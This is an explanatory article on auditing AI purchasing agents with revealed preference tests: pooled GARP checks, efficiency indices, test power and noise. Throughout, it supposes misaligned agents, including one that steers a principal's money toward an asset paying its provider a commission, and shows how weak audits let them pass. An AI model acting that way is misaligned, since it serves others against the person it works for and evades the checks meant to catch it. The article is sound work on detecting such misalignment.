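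One utility function fits all four choices. It gives a bundle of c pounds of coffee and t pounds of tea a utility equal to the lower of 4c + 2t and c + 2t + 12. The manager's (4, 2) and the agent's (2, 6) both have a utility of 20, and no bundle affordable at those prices has more. The manager's (6, 2) and the agent's (4, 3) both have a utility of 22, which is the maximum at the other prices.

That function need not describe either party. A chooser with the utility function c^0.4 × t^0.6, a standard form that economists call Cobb-Douglas, would spend 40% of its budget on coffee at all prices. If this is the agent's actual utility function, the agent strictly prefers (2, 6) to (4, 2). The manager chose (4, 2) when she could have had (2, 6), so she can't have the same preference. A pass proves only that at least one common utility function exists, so two parties can pass even when their preferences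 differ, as they do in this case.

Surana offers a way to measure how much two people's preferences could still differ when their choices pass the test. The measure is the Kemeny distance, the share of pairs of bundles that the two people rank in opposite orders. Choices usually leave some pairs unranked, so Surana calculates the smallest and largest distances compatible with both people's choices, assuming that neither is ever indifferent.

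On that assumption, the manager ranks the four bundles (6, 2), (4, 3), (4, 2), (2, 6), from best to worst. The bundle (4, 3) must come second because she chose (6, 2) over it, and it has as much coffee as (4, 2) and more tea. The agent's Cobb-Douglas ranking is (2, 6), (4, 3), (6, 2), (4, 2). In two of the six pairs, one bundle has as much of one good and more of the other, so the manager and the agent both rank it higher. They disagree about the other four pairs. An auditor who had only their choices could be sure of just two of these disagreements.

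So a pass is much weaker evidence of agreement than a failure is of disagreement. The difference depends on the budgets, and the auditor can improve on these two by choosing problems that a misaligned agent would fail.

### When the principal is inconsistent too

Most people violate GARP at least slightly if they make enough choices. If the principal's own choices violate it, a strict pooled test would fail every agent, including a perfect copy of the principal.

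Castillo and Freer, in *Revealed Differences*, deal with this by comparing the combined index with each person's own. They call two people revealed different if their joint choices are further from rationality than either person's separate choices, by more than a set tolerance. With the efficiency index, the combined index must fall below the lower of the two individual indices by more than that tolerance. If a principal scores 0.90 and her agent scores 0.95, a combined index of 0.89 is hardly evidence of disagreement, but 0.70 would be hard to attribute to her own inconsistency.

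The tolerance is necessary because adding choices can lower the efficiency index but never raise it. Two records from the same slightly inconsistent person will often have a lower index together than either has alone. Castillo and Freer show that a tolerance of zero is safe only if each record is long enough to reveal the full extent of that person's inconsistency. This condition is hard to meet with an office manager's two dozen choices, so an auditor should be reluctant to fail an agent over a small drop. Estimating how large a drop could arise by chance requires a statistical model of the errors.

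### Predicting what the principal could have chosen

Before the agent chooses, the auditor can also work out which choices on a new budget would be consistent with the principal's past choices. The admissible set consists of the bundles that use up the new budget and satisfy GARP together with those past choices. Varian introduced this method in 1982 to forecast demand without assuming a particular form of utility function.

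Suppose that coffee and tea both cost $1 a pound and the agent has $7. The auditor has only the manager's two purchases, and reasons as follows:

1. Her (4, 2) would now cost $6. Any bundle that uses the whole $7 is therefore strictly revealed preferred to (4, 2).
2. To avoid a contradiction, that bundle must have been unaffordable when she bought (4, 2) for $10, with coffee at $2 and tea at $1.
3. A $7 bundle with c pounds of coffee has 7 − c pounds of tea, so it would have cost 2c + (7 − c), or c + 7 dollars. This is more than $10 only if c is greater than 3.
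4. Her (6, 2) would now cost $8, which is over budget, so it adds no further restriction.

Any bundle with more than 3 pounds of coffee, up to the full 7, is admissible. An agent that buys 3 pounds or fewer fails. Exactly 3 fails because (3, 4) would have cost exactly $10 when the manager bought (4, 2), so she liked (4, 2) at least as much.

This form of the test is easier to explain to a client than a combined index. The auditor can say that the agent bought 2 pounds of coffee when the manager's choices imply more than 3. Fixing the limit in advance also stops the auditor from adjusting it after seeing what the agent did. But the limit in this example is loose. It allows four-sevenths of the ways to spend the $7, so an agent that divided the money at random would pass more than half the time.

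Better-placed observations give tighter limits. *Mutually Consistent Revealed Preference Demand Predictions* (Adams, 2019) gives the example of a consumer who spends 1 unit of money each time, buying (0.3, 0.4) at prices (2, 1) and (0.4, 0.3) at prices (1, 2). At new prices of 1.5 and 1.2, she could buy up to 0.67 units of the first good, but GARP limits her to between roughly 0.2 and 0.44. One past choice sets the lower limit and the other sets the upper limit. The limits are tight because both old budgets cross the new one near the bundles she bought. Adams notes that the range may be too wide to be useful when few old budgets cross the new one.

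Adams mainly warns that when the method is used on several new budgets, choices that are each admissible on their own may still contradict one another. The three office orders from the earlier coffee, tea and juice example illustrate this. Suppose the principal had placed order 1 and the agent had placed orders 2 and 3. Orders 2 and 3 are each consistent with order 1 and with each other, but all three together form a cycle, so no single preference fits them.

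This can't happen to a coherent agent when there are only two goods, because pairwise checks are enough. With three or more goods, the auditor should use admissible sets to explain individual failures but still run the pooled test on the complete record.

### Sorting choosers into types

The closest established use of the pooled test is in research on how much consumers' tastes differ. According to Crawford and De Rock, the economist John Gross pooled the purchases of households in a 1976 US survey and concluded that they did not share a utility function. This is unsurprising, since one household with unusual tastes is enough to make a pooled test fail, even if all the other households' choices fit the same preference.

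Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, asked the more useful question of how few utility functions would be enough to explain everyone's choices. Their method divides consumers into groups, or preference types, so that each group's pooled choices satisfy GARP, and finds upper and lower bounds on the smallest possible number of groups. In survey data with 500 observations, four or five types were enough to explain every choice. Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, showed that if the researcher looks only for contradictions between pairs of choices, finding the smallest number of types is equivalent to colouring a graph with as few colours as possible. Each person is a dot, a line joins any two people whose choices conflict, and joined dots must have different colours.

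Four or five types are enough for 500 observations partly because the data contain so little about each person, so anyone building an agent can't conclude that a handful of preferences would cover most customers. Castillo and Freer demonstrated this with an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each divided money between two risky assets on 25 random budgets. When they treated every choice as if it came from a different person, as Crawford and Pendakur's method would, all 29,550 choices fitted into just 11 types. They needed 131 types when they kept each person's 25 choices together and used their own definition of revealed differences.

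The two methods treat inconsistency differently, so the amount of data per person doesn't explain all of this gap. Some of the 131 types may also reflect noise. Even so, the comparison is a strong reason not to audit an agent on a few scattered choices, because a single choice is compatible with so many preferences that it can fit into almost any group.

The most worrying evidence about audits with just two parties comes from *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2025), which uses the monthly grocery purchases of 480 US households over 26 months. Seror repeatedly drew random samples of each household's purchases and checked whether pairs of households were compatible on those samples. On average, pairs were compatible 99% of the time, although only 7% had no conflicting purchases anywhere in their records. If two households drawn more or less at random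 nearly always pass on a sample of their purchases, passing a similar test is very weak evidence that an agent's choices are consistent with its principal's preferences.

Seror then sorted the sampled households into groups, adding each household to the first group whose pooled purchases would still satisfy GARP. Two households ended up in the same group only 37% of the time. Grouping is stricter than comparing two households alone because other households' purchases can connect the two in a cycle, even when they don't contradict each other directly. Two compatible households can also land in different groups because of the order in which the procedure considers them, so the 37% isn't the share of pairs with the same tastes. Seror warns that the figure for any particular pair depends on the sorting rule.

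These results also matter for an agent that serves several people. Castillo and Freer point out that being revealed different is not transitive. An agent could therefore pass a pooled test with each of two managers separately even though the managers' preferences conflict. If the agent should follow a single policy for the whole office, the auditor has to pool everyone's choices. The auditor should first check whether the managers pass together without the agent.

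A company whose agent serves thousands of customers separately might instead sort the customers into types and look at the agent's choices for each type. If it takes five types to explain the customers' own choices, but one utility function fits everything the agent bought for them, the agent may not be adjusting to its customers at all. It still could be, because choices tailored to different customers may happen to fit a common function.

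Andrews reviews revealed preference tests of language models in a paper revised in August 2026, and none of them pools a person's choices with a model's. Chen and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they compared GPT-3.5's efficiency index with those of human subjects. That comparison shows which chooser was more coherent, but not whether the same preferences could explain both sets of choices. The office manager and her first agent each had a perfect score, yet their pooled choices failed the test. Data for a pooled test should be easy to collect, since a model can face the same 25 budgets as each person in an experiment like the Dutch one.

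## Choosing problems that a misaligned agent would fail

A pass on the pooled test means little unless a misaligned agent would probably have failed. The auditor therefore needs to know the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a chooser whose choices violate the hypothesis.

Power depends on the budgets, the number of choices, and the kind of departure the auditor wants to detect. Most economists calculate it for people who choose at random. This is a useful first check on a set of budgets, but a misaligned agent usually has preferences of its own, and an auditor can miss it completely with budgets that would detect random choice.

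### How often a random chooser fails

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power as the share of random choosers who violate GARP. Each simulated chooser spends the whole budget, and every point on the budget line is equally likely.

Suppose the chooser faces the office manager's two $10 budgets, first with coffee at $2 a pound and tea at $1, and then with the prices swapped. The budget lines cross at 3⅓ pounds of each good. To violate GARP, the chooser must buy more than 3⅓ pounds of coffee on the first line and more than 3⅓ pounds of tea on the second. Each of those amounts can range from 0 to 5 pounds, so the choices that lead to a violation make up a third of each line. A random chooser therefore violates GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3, so the test's power is 1/9, or about 11%.

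Tolerating small violations lowers the power further. If the auditor accepts an efficiency index of 0.9, a violation counts only if each bundle costs $9 or less at the other prices. The critical part of each line shrinks to 4/15, and the power falls to 16/225, or about 7%. *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference* (Hammond and Traub, 2012) gives a similar example with a budget of $100 and prices of $1.25 and $1. If the first choice is in the critical part, a random second choice passes the exact test 56% of the time, and 78% of the time when an index of 0.9 is accepted.

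Adding budgets that cross the existing ones quickly raises the test's power, because each new choice can contradict any of the others. For example, if the chooser always has $10 and the two prices always add up to $3, all the budget lines cross at the same point.

| Number of budgets | Price of coffee | Random choosers who violate GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2, $1 | 11% |
| 3 | $2, $1.50, $1 | 33% |
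| 5 | $2 to $1 in steps of 25 cents | 69% |
| 9 | $2 to $1 in steps of 12.5 cents | 95% |

In experiments, too, power rises with the number of budgets. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2019) cites an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which people divided tokens between themselves and a stranger. The power against random choice was 78% for participants who faced 8 budgets and 95% for those who faced 11. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) found that power was practically 100% with 50 random budgets, even with a tolerance of 0.9.

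But many of the extra violations are small. With three budgets, a tolerance of 0.9 cuts the power from 33% to 17%. The problem is worse when relative prices hardly change. If coffee costs $1.10 and tea $1, and then the two prices swap, 23% of random choosers violate GARP. But no bundle on either budget line would have cost less than $9.09 at the other prices, so none of these violations would count at a tolerance of 0.9. The auditor therefore has to calculate power at the tolerance the test will use.

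### More realistic benchmarks

Hardly anyone chooses uniformly at random, and the budget lines may cross far from where real people choose. In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) therefore build artificial choosers from participants' choices. They draw one participant's choice for each budget, so an artificial chooser may combine one person's choice on the first budget with another's on the second. They then calculate how many of these choosers violate GARP.

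In one example, two people each choose from the same two budgets without violating GARP. Mixing their choices produces a violation 25% of the time if the choices are near where the budget lines cross, and never if they are elsewhere. The test's power against random choice is about 12% in both cases, because it depends only on the budgets.

Andreoni and colleagues also compared the token experiment with one in which people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. The gamble experiment looked more powerful against random choice (91% for gambles, 75% for tokens), but the two were almost equal against the artificial choosers (75% for gambles, 77% for tokens). The token experiment had fewer budgets, but its budgets crossed where people tended to choose.

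This method is close to what an auditor needs, because combining two people's choices into one artificial chooser resembles pairing a principal with an agent that has someone else's preferences. A company with records from many customers could pool each customer's choices with a stranger's and count how many pairs fail. Seror's study of US households effectively did this, and 99% of the pairs passed, so the test had only about 1% power to detect a stranger's preferences.

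Mixing people's choices exaggerates how erratic any one person is, which is a drawback for ordinary GARP tests. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also tried drawing mostly from people who had made similar choices on the other budgets. At one intermediate setting, the power fell to 36% for tokens and 49% for gambles. No setting is objectively correct, so they recommend reporting results for several.

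Hjertstrand instead keeps each person's own choices and makes only part of the spending random. If λ is the random part, the share of the budget that goes to each good is

(1 − λ) × observed share + λ × random share.

At λ = 0 the simulated person repeats the observed choices, and at λ = 1 the choices are completely random. For each λ, Hjertstrand draws random shares for every budget, mixes them with the observed ones, converts the result into quantities and runs the GARP check. The power at that λ is the proportion of simulated data sets that fail the check.

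Suppose a shopper normally spends 60% of her money on coffee, but half of her spending becomes random. Her coffee share can then be anywhere between 30% and 80%. To violate GARP on the first two budgets above, she has to spend more than two-thirds on coffee when it costs $2 and less than one-third when it costs $1. These choices have probabilities of 27% and 7%, so the test's power is only 1.8%, compared with 11% for a fully random chooser.

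Hjertstrand found similar drops among the people in the token experiment who had satisfied GARP. With 8 budgets, average power was 74% when all spending was random but 28% when half of it was. With 11 budgets, it fell from 94% to 39%. In an experiment with 50 budgets, it fell only from 98% to 80%, even though Hjertstrand had relaxed the test to allow for each participant's existing violations.

In a second version, Hjertstrand centres the random shares on the observed ones, so that a person who usually favours coffee still does so on average. With 11 budgets, power was then zero for at least half of the participants at every λ. One reason, which follows from the formula, is that the centred version leaves nothing to randomise if someone always spends everything on one good. This measure is therefore likely to tell an auditor little when the principal makes such extreme choices.

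Other measures describe how close the choices came to a violation. The Afriat power index is the factor by which all budgets would have to grow before a violation appeared. A value near 1 means that a slightly different choice could have failed. Andreoni and colleagues, who introduced the index, suggest treating values up to 1.05 as adequate if the auditor tolerates an efficiency index of 0.95. In the token experiment, 83% of the people who passed met this standard. Andreoni and colleagues' jittering index measures how much random noise must be added to the choices before 5% of the noisy copies fail, and their optimal placement index compares each budget with the best-placed one at the same relative prices.

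The Afriat power index, multiplied by the efficiency index, is a recommended starting point because it is easy to compute. In a pooled test, though, the auditor should leave out comparisons within the same budget. If the principal and the agent choose different bundles from the same budget, both bundles cost the same, so expanding the budgets by any amount makes the two choices contradict each other. The index is then 1, apparently the best possible score, however badly the auditor chose the budgets.

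### Comparing the pass rate with chance

When an auditor tests many choosers, the test's power also helps to interpret the pass rate. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed taking the share of actual choosers who pass and subtracting the share of all possible outcomes that would pass. For GARP, researchers usually estimate the second share by simulating random choosers. The result, Selten's measure of predictive success, ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means the theory does no better than chance.

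Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, applied this measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change how successful economic theory appears to be. Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, used data on 671 households from a Spanish expenditure survey, each observed over eight quarters. GARP scored 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.033. The published scores imply that about 92% of the households passed, but so did about 91% of the random choosers.

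Small violations can be just as misleading as high pass rates, because random choices can also produce small violations. In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) studied two years of grocery purchases by 977 households in the Denver area. They calculated the cheapest way to remove enough comparisons to eliminate all cycles, counting each comparison at the difference in cost between the two bundles. This averaged 0.16% of a household's spending, compared with only 0.45% for random choosers with the same budgets.

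A company could use Selten's measure for an agent that serves many customers, but it should replace the random choosers with simulated misaligned agents. If the real agent passes for 92% of customers and a misaligned one would pass for 91%, the high pass rate is almost no evidence that the real agent's choices agree with customers' preferences.

### An agent with different preferences

Dean and Martin also pooled the purchases of 30 households at a time. Eliminating the cycles now required removing comparisons worth about 12% of spending, compared with 8% for a pool of households that chose at random. So the pooled data looked less consistent when it came from real households with different tastes. A test's power against random choice is therefore a poor guide to its power against different preferences, and can err in either direction.

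Suppose a principal always spends 60% of her money on coffee, while her agent always spends 40%. Both are coherent. The auditor gives each of them $10 and the first two budgets from above.

| Prices (coffee, tea) | Principal buys | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2, $1 | 3 coffee, 4 tea | 2 coffee, 6 tea |
| $1, $2 | 6 coffee, 2 tea | 4 coffee, 3 tea |

The pooled choices satisfy GARP. Each of the four bundles would have cost at least $11 at the other prices, so the only comparisons are ties between bundles from the same budget. The agent will pass however often the auditor repeats these two problems. The auditor can detect this problem from the Afriat power index, which is 1.10 without the same-budget comparisons, well above 1.05.

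Adding the third budget, with both goods at $1.50, raises the test's power against random choosers from 11% to 33%. But the agent still passes, so the test's power against this agent remains zero. The agent first fails with the five budgets in the earlier table, and only narrowly, with an efficiency index of 0.989.

The auditor can catch it with two budgets by making the relative prices less extreme. When coffee costs $1.10 and tea $1, the principal buys 5.45 pounds of coffee and 4 of tea. When the prices are swapped, the agent buys 4 pounds of coffee and 5.45 of tea. Each party's bundle would have cost $9.85 at the prices the other faced, so each rejected a cheaper bundle that the other chose. The pooled data violate GARP, but the index is 0.985, so an auditor who tolerates anything above 0.95 would still pass the agent.

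Better budgets cannot solve this problem. A third person whose utility is the square root of coffee times tea would always spend half her money on each good. If she spent it in the principal's proportions instead, she would be as well off as if she had spent about 98% of it in her own way, because √(0.6 × 0.4) is about 98% of √(0.5 × 0.5). The same is true of the agent's proportions. Her utility function therefore fits both parties' choices once every budget shrinks by slightly more than 2%, so the pooled index for this pair can never fall below about 0.98, whatever the prices and however many choices there are.

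The table extends the calculation to larger disagreements. In each case, coffee is the more expensive good in one budget, and the other budget swaps the two prices. The second column gives the price ratio below which the agent fails the exact test.

| Share spent on coffee (principal, agent) | Agent fails if the price ratio is below | Lowest index any budgets can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 1.5 | 0.980 |
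| 70%, 30% | 2.33 | 0.917 |
| 80%, 20% | 4 | 0.800 |

At a tolerance of 0.95, the pooled test has no power against the first agent. At 0.9, it has none against the second either, although that agent spends less than half as much on coffee as the principal wants. A tolerance that seems modest when judging one person's consistency can hide a large difference between two people's preferences. If the auditor cares about differences of this size, the efficiency index is the wrong basis for the verdict. The exact test can detect them, but it needs another way to allow for ordinary mistakes.

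### Placing the budgets

For the 60/40 pair, the price ratio has to be between 1 and 1.5 because the budget lines must cross between the two parties' choices. If the auditor draws the ratio at random between 1 and 3, a quarter of the budget pairs will reveal the misalignment. With ten random pairs, or 20 choices by each party, the auditor would catch the agent at least 94% of the time. With a single pair at a ratio of 1.2, the auditor would always catch it if both parties chose exactly as predicted.

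These budgets are suited to detecting one particular disagreement. An agent that spends half its money on coffee would pass a test with any single pair of swapped prices, because neither it nor its principal would ever spend more than half on tea. To detect that agent too, an auditor has to vary the amount of money as well as the prices.

An auditor can usually ask an AI agent many more questions than the principal has time to answer, and can design those questions around choices the principal has already made. Hammond and Traub used this idea to test individual people. Each of their 41 students faced 16 rounds of up to three investment choices, and a computer set the later budgets based on the earlier answers. The third budget line ran through the student's first two choices, so only a point between them was consistent with GARP.

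In an audit, the principal could make the first two choices and the agent the third. The 60% principal bought 3 pounds of coffee and 4 of tea in one case, and 6 and 2 in the other. Both bundles cost $18 when coffee is $2 a pound and tea is $3, so the agent is given those prices and an $18 budget. It passes only if it buys between 3 and 6 pounds of coffee. Since the budget would buy up to 9 pounds, two-thirds of random choosers fail. But the 40% agent buys 3.6 pounds and passes.

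Now suppose the agent gets $7.10, with both goods at $1 a pound. It could buy the principal's first bundle for $7, but it buys 2.84 pounds of coffee and 4.26 of tea. That would have cost $9.94 when the principal spent $10 on her first bundle, so the pooled data violate GARP. Only 41% of random choosers would fail this question, fewer than would fail the other one, but the agent the auditor is looking for fails it. An agent that spends half its money on coffee would pass, though it would fail if it had $8.85 and coffee cost $1.60.

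These examples suggest the following procedure:

1. Describe the misalignment in terms of choices. "The agent ignores her budget" is too vague to simulate. "The agent puts 40% of the money into coffee, where she would put 60%" is specific enough. For a travel agent, it could be "the agent treats an hour saved as worth $80, where she would pay $30".
2. Predict what the principal and the misaligned agent would choose from a range of possible budgets, using her past choices where they exist.
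3. Pick budgets whose lines cross between the two predictions. If several kinds of misalignment matter, include some budgets for each.
4. Simulate the whole audit many times, with realistic variation in both parties' choices, and apply the same test and tolerance as in the real one. The share of simulated audits that the misaligned agent fails is the power.
5. Simulate an agent that shares the principal's preferences but makes the same kinds of mistakes. If it fails nearly as often, the test cannot tell the two apart.
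6. Settle the budgets and the tolerance before seeing the real agent's choices, and report the power next to the result.

The variation in the fourth step matters because well-placed budgets often leave only a small gap between the misaligned agent's usual purchase and one that would pass. In the $7.10 question, an agent fails if it buys less than 2.9 pounds of coffee, and the misaligned agent usually buys 2.84. Small fluctuations in how much it buys would let it pass almost half the time, so it is better to use several such questions than one.

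A useful report would state, for example, that the agent passed a test that an agent with a 40% coffee share would fail in 90% of simulations and an agent with a 50% share would fail in 15%. The client can then see that the audit has largely ruled out a 40% share but not a 50% share. She could not learn this from a single figure for random choosers.

### Testing for a narrower kind of preference

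GARP allows any stable preference that favours having more, which is one reason it is so easy to pass. An auditor can detect more misalignment by making stronger assumptions about preferences. If the auditor assumed that both parties always spend fixed shares of their budgets, one choice from each would be enough to distinguish a 60% share from a 40% share. But the conclusion would be unreliable if the principal's share varies with prices.

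Under expected utility, a common assumption about financial choices, the chooser assigns a utility to each possible payout, weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, and one asset pays $1 a unit only in the first while another pays $1 a unit only in the second. Polisson and colleagues point out that a single choice can then violate expected utility, though it can never violate GARP. Anyone who buys more of the more expensive asset could have swapped the two quantities, faced the same chances of the same payouts, and saved money.

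A principal might always put half her money into each of two assets, while her agent always puts 60% into the first, perhaps because its provider earns a commission on it. Each has $10 to spend in each of two problems. The first asset costs $1.10 and the second $1 in one problem, and the prices are reversed in the other. The principal's and agent's pooled choices satisfy GARP. But when the first asset costs $1.10, the agent buys 5.45 units of it and 4 of the other. Swapping the quantities would have saved 15 cents without changing the risk, so the agent fails the expected utility test, while the principal passes.

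Most violations are harder to spot, because the chooser could have picked any of infinitely many bundles. Polisson and colleagues reduce the problem to a finite one with their lattice method. They list zero and every payout in the chosen bundles, then form a grid from all combinations of these amounts. In their example, someone chooses the bundles (2, 5), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets. The listed amounts are the whole numbers from 0 to 6, so the grid has 49 points.

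The next step is to look for a utility number for each payout, with larger payouts getting larger numbers. Each chosen bundle must have at least as high an expected utility as every grid point within its budget, and a strictly higher one than any that would have left money unspent. When the probabilities are known, a linear programming solver can check whether such numbers exist. In the example, one solution is 0, 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Polisson and colleagues prove that if the numbers work on the grid, some continuous, increasing utility function works for all the bundles in the budgets. The method doesn't assume that people dislike risk, and it can produce an efficiency index.

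They applied it to 93 Berkeley students who had each made 50 investment choices in an earlier experiment. At a tolerance of 0.9, 75 students passed GARP, and 48 of them also passed the expected utility test. The expected utility test is far more demanding, since almost none of the random data sets that passed GARP at that tolerance also passed it.

However, 27 of the 75 students who passed GARP did not fit the extra assumption. As with GARP, the auditor should therefore run the narrower test on the principal's choices first, and use it for the pooled data only if those choices pass. If they don't, a somewhat broader model may still fit. Rank-dependent utility, which lets people give too much or too little weight to probabilities, fitted 63 of the 75 students, and random data that passed GARP still almost never satisfied it.

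The assumption also covers the agent's beliefs. In the commission example, an agent that wrongly thought the first outcome had a 60% chance could have made the same purchases while trying to serve the principal. The expected utility test takes the probabilities as given, so that agent would fail too. The power figures from the Berkeley data describe random choices, so an auditor who worries about an agent that takes too much risk still has to simulate such an agent.

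## Allowing for random choice and small errors

Suppose an agent ranks the daytime flight above the overnight one, and the overnight one above the non-stop, but picks the wrong flight one time in ten. If an auditor offers it each pair once, its three picks form a cycle 9% of the time. If the auditor repeats this with ten such sets of three flights, the agent has a 61% chance of failing SARP at least once, even though its preference never changes.

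*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) models a chooser that has a fixed preference but may pick the worse of two options, with a probability that can depend on the pair. An exact test treats each of these mistakes as proof that the chooser has no preference. Varian argued in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (1990) that exact optimisation isn't a very interesting hypothesis, since hardly anyone optimises exactly. Whether someone comes close is usually what matters. Exact tests are a bigger problem with AI agents, because an auditor can ask an agent thousands of questions, and almost any chooser that makes mistakes will eventually fail.

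### Measuring the noise

People choose differently when a choice is repeated because they get tired, lose interest or are nearly indifferent between the options. A language model's answers vary for other reasons. The model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers (sampling noise). The answer can also change with the wording of the question or the order of the options.

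An auditor can measure sampling noise by asking the same question many times, each time in a new session, and can measure order effects by swapping the options and changing nothing else. If the agent picks the daytime flight 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, order matters, but the agent favours the daytime flight either way. If the figures are 90% and 10%, the agent usually picks whichever option comes first.

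Suppose the auditor measures the effect of wording by writing the office's $10 coffee-and-tea question in 20 ways and asking each version four times. Spending on coffee has a standard deviation of 30 cents among answers to the same version, and the averages for the 20 versions have a standard deviation of 40 cents. Sampling noise alone would give those averages a standard deviation of 0.30/√4, or 15 cents, so differences in wording contribute a standard deviation of √(0.40² − 0.15²), or about 37 cents. A single answer to a randomly chosen version therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.37²), or about 48 cents, rather than the 30 cents the auditor would have estimated by repeating only one version.

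Operators can often turn off sampling, which makes repeated answers nearly identical but doesn't remove the effects of wording and order. The auditor should test the agent with the settings it uses in deployment.

The principal's noise is harder to measure because she may remember her earlier answer. The auditor can hide a few repeated problems among new ones, or wait a week before repeating them. Borrowing a noise estimate from another setting is risky, because a principal who is careful with lottery questions may be careless about office supplies. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found no correlation between people's consistency in experiments and in their recorded shopping, and only moderate correlations between experiments.

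Repeating a choice shows how much the chooser's answers vary, but not what they would have picked without noise. *Time Will Tell* (2018) points out that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices alone without assuming something about the noise. It proposes response times as a partial solution, and gives a condition on their distribution under which choices reveal preferences whatever form the noise takes. This method is more promising for the principal than for the agent, whose response time depends on things like server load and the length of the answer.

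### Where the 0.95 cut-off comes from

The simplest way to allow for noise is to accept any efficiency index above a cut-off, and the most familiar cut-off is 0.95. Varian suggested it in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (1990), where he wrote that 5%, the "magic number" of significance tests, was probably a reasonable threshold for calling a violation small. In his other 1990 paper, he adopted a 95% efficiency level "perhaps for sentimental reasons".

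The 5% in a significance test is the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, whereas the 5% allowed by an efficiency index cut-off of 0.95 is a share of the budget. The chance that a coherent agent fails this cut-off depends on the agent's noise, the budgets and the number of choices, so it need not be 5%.

Other researchers use 0.90 or 0.99. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) traces the 0.90 to a 2007 experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which most simulated random choosers scored below it. This is a better reason than sentiment, but it applies only to the budgets in that experiment.

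Varian ignored statistical significance because, with enough data, a significance test will reject even a chooser who comes very close to optimising. He preferred to ask whether the violation was large enough to matter economically. An auditor can follow his advice by agreeing beforehand with the principal on how large a violation she would tolerate. But comparing the violation with that limit does not show whether chance could have produced it.

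### Testing against random behaviour

Cherchye and colleagues answer that question with a formal test. The null hypothesis, which stands unless the data contradict it, is that the consumer chooses at random, and the alternative is that she approximately maximises some utility function. The test counts her as approximately rational only if random choices would rarely be as consistent as hers.

A random consumer, in their sense, draws the proportions in which she buys the goods from some fixed distribution and ignores prices and income. The distribution can have any shape, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that every point on the budget line is equally likely. The test works as follows:

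1. Calculate the efficiency index of the actual choices.
2. Convert each purchase into proportions. For example, 4 pounds of coffee and 2 of tea become two parts coffee to one part tea.
3. Shuffle the proportions among the budgets, and scale each purchase to use up its new budget. With $10, coffee at $1 and tea at $2, two parts to one becomes 5 pounds of coffee and 2.5 of tea.
4. Calculate the index for every possible shuffle, or for a large random sample of them. Cherchye and colleagues use 10,000 when there are more than seven purchases.
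5. Find the share of shuffles with an index at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value. If it is 5% or less, reject random behaviour at the 5% level.

If the consumer ignores prices, every shuffle was as likely as the purchases she made, so the test wrongly classifies her as rational at most 5% of the time, however few purchases there are. In one example with nine purchases, the index is high, at 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible shuffles score at least as high, so the result is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

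Cherchye and colleagues also prove that the test's power approaches 100% as the number of purchases grows, if prices vary enough and the observations are independent. They relax both conditions in an appendix. In simulations of choosers whose data satisfied GARP at an efficiency level of 0.95, the test had the following power at the 5% significance level.

| Purchases | 2 goods | 4 goods | 8 goods |
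|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 7% | 22% |
| 8 | 8% | 49% | 82% |
| 10 | 44% | 89% | 99% |
| 14 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Twenty purchases are therefore plenty for these choosers, and six are nearly useless with only two goods.

The test did well on data from an experiment in which people made 50 choices about sharing money. It rejected random behaviour at the 1% level for 72% of the 76 people who shared with one other person, and for 83% of the 65 who could give to either of two others. It did much worse on the grocery purchases of 494 US consumers. Their median index was 0.97, but the test rejected random behaviour for only 10% of them at the 1% level and 40% at the 10% level.

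Cherchye and colleagues then tested the same shoppers for a narrower kind of preference, in which the value of groceries adds to the value of the money left over. The median index fell to 0.84, but the share of shoppers for whom the test rejected randomness at the 1% level rose to 24%. So a lower index can be stronger evidence of rationality if random choosers would have scored lower still, which is hard to reconcile with any universal cut-off.

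The test can't recognise a chooser who always buys goods in the same proportions, such as an agent that orders one filter for every scoop of coffee. Shuffling identical proportions changes nothing, so the p-value is 100%, even though the agent may be doing exactly what the office needs. The theory excludes such preferences by assuming that more of any single good is always better. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2025, as *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*

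Agents whose answers barely vary cause a similar problem for other resampling methods. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), 99.9% of uniformly random choosers violated GARP on the experiment's budgets. When the researchers resampled actual choices instead, the violation rate was at least 95% for humans but between 8% and 26% for GPT, depending on the type of decision. The budgets were demanding enough to reveal violations, so GPT's rate was probably low because its answers were too similar to conflict when mixed.

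Rejecting random behaviour is evidence of coherence, but not of agreement.

### Testing for rational choice with errors

An auditor who wants to give the chooser the benefit of the doubt can make rationality the null hypothesis. In Varian's 1985 test, the consumer maximises utility exactly, but the analyst observes her purchases with normally distributed errors. Epstein and Yatchew proposed a similar test that year, and Echenique, Lee and Shum later put the errors in the prices instead.

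The same idea can test whether a principal and an agent share a preference. The four purchases by the office manager and her first agent violated GARP when pooled. Suppose each purchase misses the intended division of the $10 by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50 cents.

1. Find the smallest changes that would make the pooled purchases satisfy GARP. The manager spent $8 on coffee when it cost $2 a pound. If she had spent just under $6.67, there would be no contradiction, so the change is $1.33.
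2. Divide each change by the standard deviation, square it, and add up the results. Here the total is (1.33/0.50)², or 7.1.
3. Compare the total with 9.49, which the sum of four squared standard normal errors exceeds 5% of the time. Since 7.1 is lower, ordinary errors could explain the conflict.

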